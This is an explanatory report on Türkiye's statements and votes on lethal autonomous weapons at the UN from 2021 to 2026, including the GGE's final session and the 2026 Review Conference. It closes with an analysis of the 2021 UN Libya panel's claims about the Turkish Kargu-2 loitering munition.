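# Türkiye's position on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations

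## How the UN deals with autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014. They do most of this work in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through protocols. Since 2023 the General Assembly in New York has also passed a resolution on the subject every year. Türkiye takes part in both forums and has abstained in General Assembly votes on the subject. No treaty yet deals specifically with these weapons, and states have not agreed on a legal definition of them.

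### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Loitering munitions, drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves when they strike a target, show why autonomous weapons are hard to define. An operator may watch the drone's camera picture, pick out a particular truck and steer the drone into it, in which case the drone is in effect a slow guided missile. Alternatively, the operator may enter an area and a description, such as armoured vehicles, and launch the drone. Its software then compares the camera picture with the description and flies the drone into a matching vehicle that no person chose. The airframe and warhead may be identical in both cases, and the only difference may be a software mode.

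The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where CCW states discuss LAWS and draft text on them, uses a "working characterisation" instead of a definition. The December 2025 version, in the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still fit this description if a person set the target parameters beforehand or if a particular use kills nobody.

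The GGE reworked this paragraph until its last evening, in September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then stated for the record how to read it, according to a United Nations transcript. The test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The exclusion in the text applies if the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. If they have only named a category and the system picks targets within it, the weapon counts as a LAWS. Under this reading, the drone sent to find armoured vehicles fits the characterisation. A munition that offers both modes would seem to fit as well, even when an operator is steering it, though its owner could dispute this.

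*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing by In den Bosch to diplomats in New York, attributes the difficulty of reaching a legal definition to disputes over existing defensive systems, the role of the operator and the line between lethal and non-lethal weapons. Many armed forces already own guns and missiles that shoot down incoming fire automatically, and a broad definition would bring those under any new rules.

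States disagreed over the word "lethal" up to the final week. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one sitting, South Korea proposes adding "lethal force" to the characterisation. Panama objected that the term has no basis in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL includes duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm, and it protects civilians from injury as well as death. Ireland, backing Brazil, criticised the exclusion for targets that people have chosen, arguing that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. This objection applies directly to loitering munitions, which are designed to wait before striking. Ireland also thought it futile to look for watertight wording before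 negotiations had begun.

Much of the debate concerns meaningful human control, the idea that people must keep enough understanding of and influence over an attack to be responsible for it. In den Bosch found general agreement that some human involvement is necessary, but much less agreement on how much. He told the New York meeting that taking a device out of its box before use would "probably not" count as intervention, "but where exactly do we draw the line". His compromise was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the required involvement vary with the situation. Bangladesh went further and wanted a person to determine the specific targets. Russia wants each state to decide what form control takes. The armoured-vehicle drone would not meet Bangladesh's requirement, while under Russia's approach the state using it would judge whether entering an area and a description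 was enough.

### Geneva and New York

The CCW dates from 1980 and consists of a framework convention with five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon. The 128 states that have joined it, called High Contracting Parties, include all the major military powers, which is the main argument for working there. In den Bosch has defended the slow pace by arguing that a quick agreement with little support among militarily significant states would be worth less. The drawback is that the parties take every decision by consensus, so one state can block it.

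The General Assembly includes nearly every state and votes by majority, but its disarmament resolutions are non-binding recommendations. Drafts go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. On 6 November 2025 the committee approved that year's draft on LAWS by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), a report by Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty. In Geneva, an objection from a single High Contracting Party would have been enough to block the draft.

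The Assembly has used this freedom cautiously. In resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), it asked the Secretary-General to gather views on LAWS from governments, international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and to report on them the following year. In resolution 79/62, also titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), it provided for two days of open informal consultations in New York in 2025, where states could take up matters that the GGE had not discussed in detail. The Assembly said these talks should support the GGE, and urged the GGE to finish early, preferably by the end of 2025.

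Resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), mainly asks the CCW parties to work towards completing the GGE's set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". It provides for no new round of consultations in New York and omits a passage from the 2024 preamble that reaffirmed the Assembly's own role in peace and security. The Assembly only notes the Secretary-General's call for a legally binding instrument. The resolution sets no date for negotiations and leaves open the legal status of any result. A government could vote for all three resolutions without committing itself to a treaty, so an abstention on them expresses doubts about measures much milder than a treaty.

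The First Committee took up autonomous weapons again in October 2026, a few weeks before the CCW's Review Conference. This time 163 states voted for the resolution, seven more than the year before, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

### From the 2023 mandate to the September 2026 report

Work in Geneva began with three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces these meetings to a 2013 decision by the CCW parties. The parties then set up the GGE, which started work in 2017. Campaigners hoped the 2021 Review Conference would open treaty negotiations, but it gave the GGE another ten days of meetings and told it to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Stop Killer Robots called this mandate ambiguous.

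The November 2023 mandate was more concrete. The GGE was to formulate, again by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". It could draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether the agreement would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else. This was also the GGE's first three-year mandate, with a report due at the Review Conference at the end of 2026.

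At the second session of 2024, the chair, In den Bosch, introduced a rolling text, a draft of these elements that he revised after each round of talks. It follows the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In the December 2025 version, the first tier covers LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Most of this restates existing law, since a weapon that cannot comply with IHL is already unlawful to use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) wanted the prohibitions to go further and recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

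The second tier would affect makers and users of loitering munitions more than the first. Under it, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make autonomously. They should be able to deactivate the system in time or fit it with a self-destruct mechanism, and should prevent it from significantly altering its mission without human intervention. Other elements cover legal reviews of new weapons, realistic testing, training, bias in data and the investigation of incidents. People and states remain responsible throughout.

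Support for negotiating on this basis grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that it rose from 42 countries, on whose behalf Brazil made a statement in September 2025, to 76 a year later. Seventy of the 76 are High Contracting Parties, a majority of the 128. Decisions require consensus, however, so a majority cannot decide alone, and the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, was spent largely on addressing the other parties' objections.

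Under the December text, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. On Thursday 3 September the chair presented a new draft without the paragraph on manufacturing, a deletion that matters especially to countries that export weapons. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of that day's sitting, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening obligations states already had. He suggested that the matter could return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia said it would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons end up in other hands.

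The text was cut further before the final report. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final report does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability and traceability of systems, and it refers to international humanitarian law where earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. It keeps a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems, the requirement of human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law.

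The GGE officially adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and Human Rights Watch reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. A few days later, In den Bosch presented the result to the committee preparing the Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, the report recommends that the conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to the result of future discussions, and decide by consensus how to continue the work.

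### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Five days of talks ran over into the early hours of Saturday 21 November.

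The parties agreed "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on LAWS over the next two years, in the words of the conference president, Julien Thoni. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes Thoni as saying that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate". The work will keep the two-tier approach of sorting out which weapons IHL forbids and which states may keep under regulation. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the parties have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and attributes this to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

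Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and it is weaker than most parties wanted, but it goes further than earlier mandates. The parties asked the GGE to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 and to formulate elements of an instrument in 2023. They have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. The consensus rule still applies, however, so a state that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 can block a binding text in 2028.

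The states fall roughly into three camps. The largest wants a binding treaty. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that have expressed general support for one, and Austria has pressed for a new CCW protocol. In the second camp, Russia sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions and stresses the military and humanitarian advantages of LAWS, and the United States is reluctant to accept binding limits. The third wants the work to continue in the CCW but puts agreement among the parties ahead of any particular legal form. At the September preparatory meeting, Britain asked for a mandate that could "command broad support", and China for one that was mutually acceptable. The treaty camp has a narrower lead among the 26 states most active in the GGE's March 2026 session, of which 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position.

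## What Türkiye has said and how it has voted

Türkiye combines positions from more than one of these camps. Like Britain and China, it wants the work to stay in the CCW and to proceed by consensus. But it opposes a binding instrument, which puts it closer to the United States and Russia on the most divisive question. It has nevertheless told the General Assembly that people must keep meaningful control over military AI, and it abstained on the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 instead of voting against them.

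### Statements from 2021 to 2025

Türkiye's early contributions in Geneva are hard to reconstruct. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) lists the speakers at that year's three meetings, and Türkiye appears at least eight times. On 4 August its delegate spoke about how to characterise LAWS and, later that day, about the human role in using force. The delegate spoke three times on 29 September, once on each of the next two days, and once on 2 December, when the last meeting opened. Türkiye is not listed again for that meeting, while Russia, India and the United States spoke repeatedly. Because the lists contain only names, they show which topics Türkiye spoke on but not what it argued.

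At the First Committee in autumn 2022, Türkiye described autonomous weapons without meaningful human control as "undesirable" and in conflict with IHL, according to *The Political Landscape*, an online overview of national positions. Türkiye added that commanders and operators "have to be involved in the decision loop" and bear the ultimate responsibility for decisions about life and death. Its later statements on human control are milder. If a weapon without meaningful human control already violates IHL, a government can support human control and still see no need for a new treaty. Türkiye did not make this argument at the time, but the argument is consistent with its later statements.

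In November 2024 Türkiye submitted a working paper to the annual meeting of the CCW parties. Only one of its seven paragraphs deals with autonomous weapons, and most concern other matters, such as Gaza, Lebanon and improvised explosive devices. In that one paragraph, Türkiye (2024) called the CCW "the right forum to address challenges posed by LAWS" and said that it advocates responsible military use of AI, with transparency, accountability and attention to humanitarian concerns. It did not mention a definition or human control, and it took no position on a treaty or on whether existing IHL is sufficient. The remark about the forum was topical because the First Committee had just approved the draft that provided for consultations in New York, and the full Assembly was about to vote on it.

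Türkiye's (2025) speech to the First Committee in October 2025 covered nuclear weapons, Ukraine, Gaza, Syria and outer space, with two short paragraphs on AI. Türkiye called LAWS "a matter of strategic importance". It said it was committed to ensuring that principles of responsible use guide all AI developments, including military ones, and listed ethical safeguards, meaningful human control and compliance with applicable international law among those principles. It did not address the questions then dividing the GGE, which were which weapons the rules should cover, how much control is enough, and whether the result should bind states. Almost any government could have agreed with its remarks on AI, whether it voted for or against that year's resolution on LAWS.

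The Secretary-General's 2024 report, A/79/88, compiles the views that governments sent in response to the 2023 resolution. It is another possible source for these years, but whether Türkiye contributed is unconfirmed.

### The final GGE session in 2026

Türkiye was much more specific in the GGE's last week. On 31 August 2026, the first day, the chair asked delegations to go straight to the paragraph characterising LAWS. Türkiye instead began by listing objections to the whole text, according to a machine-generated United Nations (2026) transcript. Its general complaint was that the document had started as a record of what states agreed on but now read in places like a set of new obligations. Türkiye regarded the document as a "technical, non-binding reference" and wanted a clause saying that it neither created nor changed any state's rights or duties.

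Several of Türkiye's objections were about law. The drafters had changed "should" to "must" in some paragraphs, and Türkiye could accept "must" only where states already had the obligation. It also objected to a general reference to international law because, in its view, IHL is the body of law that governs the conduct of hostilities. This is hard to reconcile with its speech ten months earlier, when it endorsed compliance with applicable international law and norms without limiting this to IHL.

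Türkiye also pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The draft borrowed from Article 36 of the protocol, which requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. Türkiye would not accept the borrowed wording in a document meant for both parties and non-parties to the protocol.

A rule of customary international law can bind a state that has not signed a treaty containing it. A rule is customary if states follow it consistently and believe the law requires them to. Türkiye argued that most of the obligations under discussion did not meet this standard, but it did not say which ones did. Its argument is stronger for weapon reviews, testing and similar procedures than for the core IHL rules on targeting, which are widely accepted as customary.

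Türkiye welcomed the chair's acceptance that humans may exercise control "directly or indirectly". It asked him to restore a deleted sentence saying that control does not imply constant direct control. It also wanted the words "while active in an operational context" restored to one of the control measures. Without them, it argued, the measure could apply throughout a system's life cycle and cause problems for systems that need some autonomy to complete a mission or defend themselves when communications are degraded or under electronic or cyber attack. This is a practical concern for any drone maker, because a drone that loses its radio link must abort, crash or continue on its own software.

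Türkiye's main concern was what the definition left out. It wanted the exclusion for targets that people have chosen "preserved in full". Unlike the United States, Russia, India, Israel and China, it did not ask that day for the definition to mention lethality. Later in the same sitting, Brazil cited loitering munitions that might search for hours or days, and proposed that the exclusion apply only if the operator also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Pakistan said that if operators could define a "group of targets" by its characteristics, a munition sent against a whole category of objects over a wide area would fall outside the definition.

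The chair replied that Türkiye had made his life easy, since he had often said himself that the GGE was not drafting a binding instrument. His revised draft of 3 September then came closer to Türkiye's position on some points. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that sitting, he had changed the paragraph on legal reviews to address "concerns over varying national obligations" and altered two others for similar reasons. The final report also refers to IHL instead of international law as a whole. He did not attribute these changes to Türkiye, and other states outside Additional Protocol I, including the United States, India and Israel, also had reasons to want them.

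### What Türkiye accepted in September

On the evening of 4 September, shortly before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye said it was ready to join the consensus. It called the elements "a significant achievement" and a solid basis for work under the next mandate. It then attached a series of understandings, recorded in the United Nations transcript, and asked for them to be posted on the CCW's website.

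Under these understandings, "must" applies to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations, and a state can accept the word without accepting that the rule is customary law. Each state would carry out legal reviews according to its own obligations, so a party to Additional Protocol I would have to follow Article 36 and Türkiye would not, even if both had bought the same munition.

Türkiye also said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It understood another provision to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Those two uses are fairly uncontroversial, but "including" leaves room for others, and an operator who enters an area and a target description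 before launch has arguably authorised the mission parameters. Türkiye did not say whether software may choose the target under such an authorisation. Its 2022 demand that commanders and operators be "in the decision loop" is compatible with this position only if they can meet it by making their last decision before launch.

The chair said that choosing a category of targets does not exempt a system from the definition, which narrowed the exclusion Türkiye had defended on the first day. Speaking minutes later, Türkiye's delegate opened by saying she would not discuss that paragraph, and she did not comment on the chair's reading. She did describe the definition as descriptive and open to future revision, which gives Türkiye a way to contest his reading later.

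Türkiye restated its "consistent position" that the GGE's work should not lead to a legally binding instrument or lay the groundwork for one. It also said that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Türkiye exports armed drones and loitering munitions, so these reservations protect an existing industry.

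In line with this position, Türkiye did not join the states ready to negotiate on the rolling text. It is not among the 39 High Contracting Parties in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), or among the slightly different group of 39 for which Brazil spoke on 31 August 2026. Being outside Additional Protocol I does not by itself explain Türkiye's absence, because Pakistan has not ratified the protocol either but joined both statements.

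Türkiye is less isolated here than its voting record in New York might suggest. Of NATO's 32 members, 16 joined Brazil's statement in 2025, and Greece and Hungary brought the total to 18 in 2026. The other 14 include Türkiye, Britain, Canada, Poland, the United States and the Netherlands, whose ambassador was chairing the talks. Absence from the list can mean several things, but Türkiye made clear what its own absence meant in its statement of 4 September.

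No Turkish statement from the November Review Conference is available. The parties adopted the new mandate there by consensus, so Türkiye did not block it. Because the mandate leaves the instrument's legal status open, Türkiye can take part while still opposing a treaty. This will be harder if the drafts start to look like a protocol.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Türkiye abstained in New York three years in a row. There it has to vote yes, vote no or abstain, and cannot attach detailed understandings to a text and then join a consensus.

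| Year | Resolution on LAWS | Yes | No | Abstained | Türkiye | Others abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, United Arab Emirates |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained | China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and 11 others |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained | China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and 3 others |
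| 2026 | First Committee draft | 163 | – | – | No roll call found | – |

China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were the only other states to abstain all three times. Abstentions fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025 as some governments changed their votes, but Türkiye abstained again. Its vote on the October 2026 draft is unknown, and there is no record yet of a plenary vote on that draft.

The first of these votes was the most unusual for a NATO member. In the UN General Assembly roll call of 22 December 2023, all 30 of Türkiye's allies at the time voted yes, including the United States, Britain and France. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted no. South Korea, Serbia and Ukraine also voted yes, so neither a large arms industry nor a war at home ruled out supporting the text. In 2024 several members on NATO's eastern flank, including Poland, abstained along with Türkiye. In 2025 Türkiye abstained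 again, while the United States went further and voted against the resolution.

### Possible reasons for the abstentions

Türkiye does not appear to have publicly explained these votes, so its motives can only be inferred. Its statements suggest two motives, a preference for the CCW and opposition to a treaty.

Türkiye's preference for the CCW fits its first two votes well. With the 2023 resolution, the General Assembly itself began gathering views on LAWS. With the 2024 resolution, it arranged consultations in New York, outside the CCW, a forum where Türkiye can block decisions. Campaigners hoped to use those consultations to move towards a treaty. In *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch urged governments to attend "with the goal of adopting a legally binding treaty". A government that wanted neither a treaty nor a second forum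 therefore had reason to be cautious about these resolutions.

The worry that New York would displace Geneva is a weaker explanation for the 2025 vote, because no new consultations were planned in New York. Türkiye could have voted yes if that had been its only worry. But the resolution referred to completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and Türkiye holds that the GGE's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Opposition to a treaty therefore explains all three abstentions better than a preference for the CCW does. The two overlap, because in the CCW Türkiye can help to ensure that no binding text emerges without its consent.

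This opposition does not fully explain the votes either. The United States was also reluctant to accept binding rules in 2023, but it voted yes because the resolution required so little. Türkiye may have been more worried about momentum toward binding rules, or it may have kept to its first vote for consistency. It had less reason to vote no, which would have put it beside Russia and Belarus and been hard to reconcile with its public support for human control. It has also left the most visible resistance in Geneva to others. In 2024, Human Rights Watch named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states using the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations, and did not mention Türkiye.

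Türkiye's 2025 votes support this reading. It voted for resolution 80/58, on AI in the military domain as a whole, but abstained on the resolution about autonomous weapons. So it has no general objection to the Assembly taking up military AI, only a difficulty with LAWS, where the CCW already has a process that most states want to end in binding rules.

Türkiye has also been active in Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of intergovernmental meetings outside the CCW that produces non-binding texts. In May 2024 it hosted a regional workshop in Istanbul for regional organisations and countries from South-East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia. It mentioned the workshop in its CCW paper that November, immediately after calling the CCW the right forum for LAWS. Türkiye presumably saw no conflict between the two because each government can decide how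 to apply REAIM's principles of responsible use to its own weapons.

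## The Kargu-2 and the 2021 UN report on Libya

In March 2021, five months before Türkiye's delegates discussed LAWS in Geneva, a UN panel issued the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The Panel's members are independent investigators who report to the Security Council on breaches of the Libya sanctions. In describing the 2020 fighting near Tripoli, they cited the Kargu-2, a drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, as an example of a lethal autonomous weapons system. By June, news outlets were asking whether the Kargu-2 had carried out the first killing by an autonomous weapon, though the Panel had not said that it had.

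### The drone and how STM advertised it

The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition with four rotors, a camera, image-recognition software and an explosive charge. The basic Kargu weighs 7.6 to 7.8 kg, according to TurDef's *STM Tests Its New Kargu FPV Kamikaze UAV with Warhead*. The Kargu-2 works from camera images, and STM designed it for use against people, as the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu explains in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, instead homes in on radar signals and so attacks air defences.

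Around 2020 and 2021, STM advertised the drone as having a good deal of autonomy. iAfrikan's *AI-powered drone deployed in Libya has possibly killed people* (2021) quotes STM's promise of an "autonomous and precise hit with minimal collateral damage". STM also wrote that "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" enabled the drone to respond to fixed or moving targets, such as vehicles and persons. That wording appears in a June 2021 article from The Verge, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook. According to The Independent, STM said that the software selects and engages targets and that 20 drones can work together as a swarm.

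STM describes a newer model more cautiously. Its product page, *KARGU FPV Kamikaze UAV*, refers to an "operator-controlled real-time vision system". The software tracks moving targets and steers the final dive, and the operator can abort the mission. But this is a different drone, about half the weight of the original, so the new wording is not a retraction of what STM said about the Kargu-2. TurDef lists automatic target recognition among the features the new model takes from the old one.

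A weapon can have image recognition without choosing its own targets. The software may only label objects on the operator's screen, or it may track an object the operator has marked and fly the drone into it even if the radio link fails. A person picks the target in both cases, so neither function by itself makes the drone a LAWS.

*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), makes a similar distinction. If the drones in Libya only locked onto targets and tracked them, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles than to LAWS, but if they could find and distinguish targets by themselves, as STM's advertising suggested, they would meet most definitions of LAWS. The commentary also warns against relying on a defence contractor's claims about AI.

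### The fighting near Tripoli

Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli in April 2019. The UN-recognised Government of National Accord held the city, and by the end of the year neither side could make progress. Haftar had the stronger air force. The government had Turkish Bayraktar TB-2 armed drones, but Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which the United Arab Emirates had supplied, shot them down easily.

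Türkiye changed this balance by sending frigates, anti-aircraft missiles and guns, and military advisers after it signed a military agreement with the government in November 2019. On 27 March 2020 the prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced an offensive, Operation Peace Storm. Government forces broke out of Tripoli with support from Turkish howitzers and rocket launchers. They retook the western coast in April and had pushed Haftar's forces away from the capital by early June.

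The Panel gave no date for any Kargu-2 strike, though press accounts usually date the attack to March 2020. It dated Serraj's announcement but said only that the pursuit of Haftar's forces came after the breakout. Its table of arms transfers lists 27 May 2020 as the date the Panel identified the Kargu-2.

### What the Panel wrote

The headlines were based on two sentences in paragraph 63 of a 548-page document. In the first, the Panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged". This wording fits both autonomous and remotely piloted operation. Software can hunt down a convoy, but so can a pilot watching a camera feed, and "remotely engaged" may suggest a person at the controls some distance away.

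The Panel wrote that the attackers were "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". The first group are larger armed drones, such as the TB-2, which people fly. Because of the "or", the sentence does not attribute any particular attack to the autonomous weapons. The Panel was firmer in paragraph 64, where it wrote that both kinds of weapon continually harassed the retreating forces. It therefore claimed that what it called LAWS took part, but it did not describe any specific strike by a Kargu-2.

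The Panel's examples of LAWS were "the STM Kargu-2 (see annex 30) and other loitering munitions". On the most natural reading, this counts loitering munitions in general as LAWS, which is a very broad use of the term. Elsewhere, in the table of transfers and the title of annex 30, the Panel called the Kargu-2 just a "loitering munition". That annex is a one-page infographic, one of a series presenting the Panel's evidence of major embargo violations. Its main purpose was therefore to support the finding that the drone had reached Libya.

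The second sentence is the best evidence for autonomous use. It describes the LAWS as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with the operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". A fire-and-forget missile also needs no link after launch, but somebody has already picked its target, whereas "find" implies that the weapon searches for one. "Were programmed" also appears to describe the drones in Libya, not just the model in general. Still, a weapon that does not require a link may have one, and a capability may go unused, so an operator could have watched every flight and approved every target.

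The Panel gave no source specifically for this sentence. A footnote to the whole subsection lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, the Panel's own analysis, two published papers and social media commentary. In the Aviation Week article *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, Trimble traced the Kargu-2 claim to a single confidential source. But the footnote citing that source follows the report's next sentence, which is about the jamming of Haftar's drones.

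Good evidence would have been hard to get. UNIDIR pointed out that an autonomous drone looks like any other drone to people on the ground, and that even taking one apart may not reveal what it can do. The drones' settings and mission records would have helped more, but whoever used the drones would have had them. Türkiye gave the Panel no detailed answers about arms supplies, and Haftar's liaison officer did not reply to the Panel's letters.

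The Panel also did not identify who launched the drones. Turkish advisers were working with the government's forces and Turkish personnel were operating some of the intelligence equipment, so the drone operators could have been Libyan or Turkish.

The Panel also did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed or injured anyone. According to The Verge's article, as Rešlová reprints it, paragraph 64 says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" because of the drones. In the Panel's report, those words refer to the Pantsir air-defence systems. Some of their crew members may have died, but the Panel did not say so, and it attributed these losses to the larger armed drones as well.

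### The claim of a first autonomous killing

The passage went largely unnoticed until late May 2021, when New Scientist and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported it. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher who studies drone warfare, wrote in the Bulletin that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing someone (quoted in Connecticut Public, 2021).

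Other outlets omitted this condition or misquoted the Panel. A CNET article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, left the piloted drones out of its quotation from paragraph 63, so readers would have concluded that only LAWS had done the hunting. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* attributed the phrase "autonomous mode" to the report, but paragraph 63 does not contain it. iAfrikan stated that nobody had been operating the drone. In 2022, Military Africa was still reporting as fact that the drone had killed a person without instructions.

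Kallenborn was more careful in interviews. In *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), he told The New York Times that the Panel's report "heavily implies, but does not state" that the drone chose its own target and harmed someone. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he said it was unknown whether anyone had used the Kargu-2 autonomously against people, but that the weapon was capable of it. Much of the public evidence for that capability came from STM's advertising.

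Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, was more sceptical. He accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but not that anyone knew it had been. He also noted that the same fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it difficult to attribute casualties to one weapon. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether the report contained much news. She told The New York Times that loitering munitions with some autonomy had already appeared in several conflicts, and that the Panel had not said how independently the ones in Libya acted. According to a Utrecht University blog, she thought the Panel's label was the new element. Stop Killer Robots took the report more seriously and called on states to respond officially.

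McDonald's position fits the text best. Kallenborn had reason to read "fire, forget and find" as implying an autonomous attack, but the Panel gave no details establishing that one took place.

The UN report's description of the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is easier to defend than the headlines saying it had attacked people autonomously. Under the GGE chair's 2026 interpretation, a Kargu-2 that could search for a category of target would be a LAWS even if an operator had steered it in every attack. The description holds only if the drone had this capability, which STM advertised but later denied.

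Nasu, writing for the Lieber Institute, thought the search for a first death distracted from the legal questions. Retreating soldiers are generally lawful targets, but wounded or surrendering ones are not. Image software might detect that a man has dropped his rifle but not that he is unconscious. Using a drone while knowing that it could not spare such people might amount to an order to give no quarter, which violates IHL. The Panel documented other violations in Libya but did not say whether anyone had used the Kargu-2 unlawfully.

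According to Nasu, a commander could comply with the law without having a person approve each strike, by limiting where and when the drone operates, for example to an area where no civilians are expected. Türkiye later took a similar position in the GGE, holding that references to human control set no standard beyond existing IHL.

### The Turkish denials

STM did not answer The New York Times, but its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied to Nikkei Asia that the drone attacks autonomously, according to The EurAsian Times. He said an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the drone strikes. He said the autonomous technology was only for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. He said of autonomous technology more generally, "We are not there yet".

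This is hard to reconcile with the advertised "autonomous and precise hit", unless STM meant only that the drone steers itself into a target the operator has picked. It also differs from the Panel's account, because an operator can cancel an attack only while the link to the drone is working. STM had a commercial interest in both versions, since autonomy may attract buyers but a reputation for making killer robots may deter governments. Güleryüz was hoping to export the drone to Asia at the time, and Azerbaijan has since acquired it, according to TurDef's *STM Tests HEAT Warhead for Kargu Kamikaze UAV*.

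İsmail Demir, then head of the state defence-industry agency, also rejected the allegation. He said that Türkiye did not attack in that way, and that its armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order and never engage a target they have not identified with complete certainty. Güleryüz had suggested that the technology was not ready, but TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* also quotes Demir as saying, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field."

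Demir's assurance concerned the procedures of the Turkish armed forces, which may not have applied if Libyan units launched the drones. Neither denial included flight records or a technical description of the software, so the evidence on Türkiye's side is no better than the Panel's.

The Panel has since sent the Security Council more final reports, including those accompanying its *Letter dated 24 May 2022 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2022) and *Letter dated 6 December 2024 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2024). It is unconfirmed whether they add anything about the Kargu-2.

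### The arms embargo

The Panel was much clearer that the Kargu-2's transfer to Libya violated the UN arms embargo, and it named Türkiye as responsible. The embargo, set out in resolution 1970 of 2011, requires all states to prevent the direct or indirect supply of arms to the country. The Panel also found that Türkiye had violated it by transferring howitzers, frigates and armoured vehicles. The finding on the Kargu-2 does not depend on whether the drone operated autonomously.

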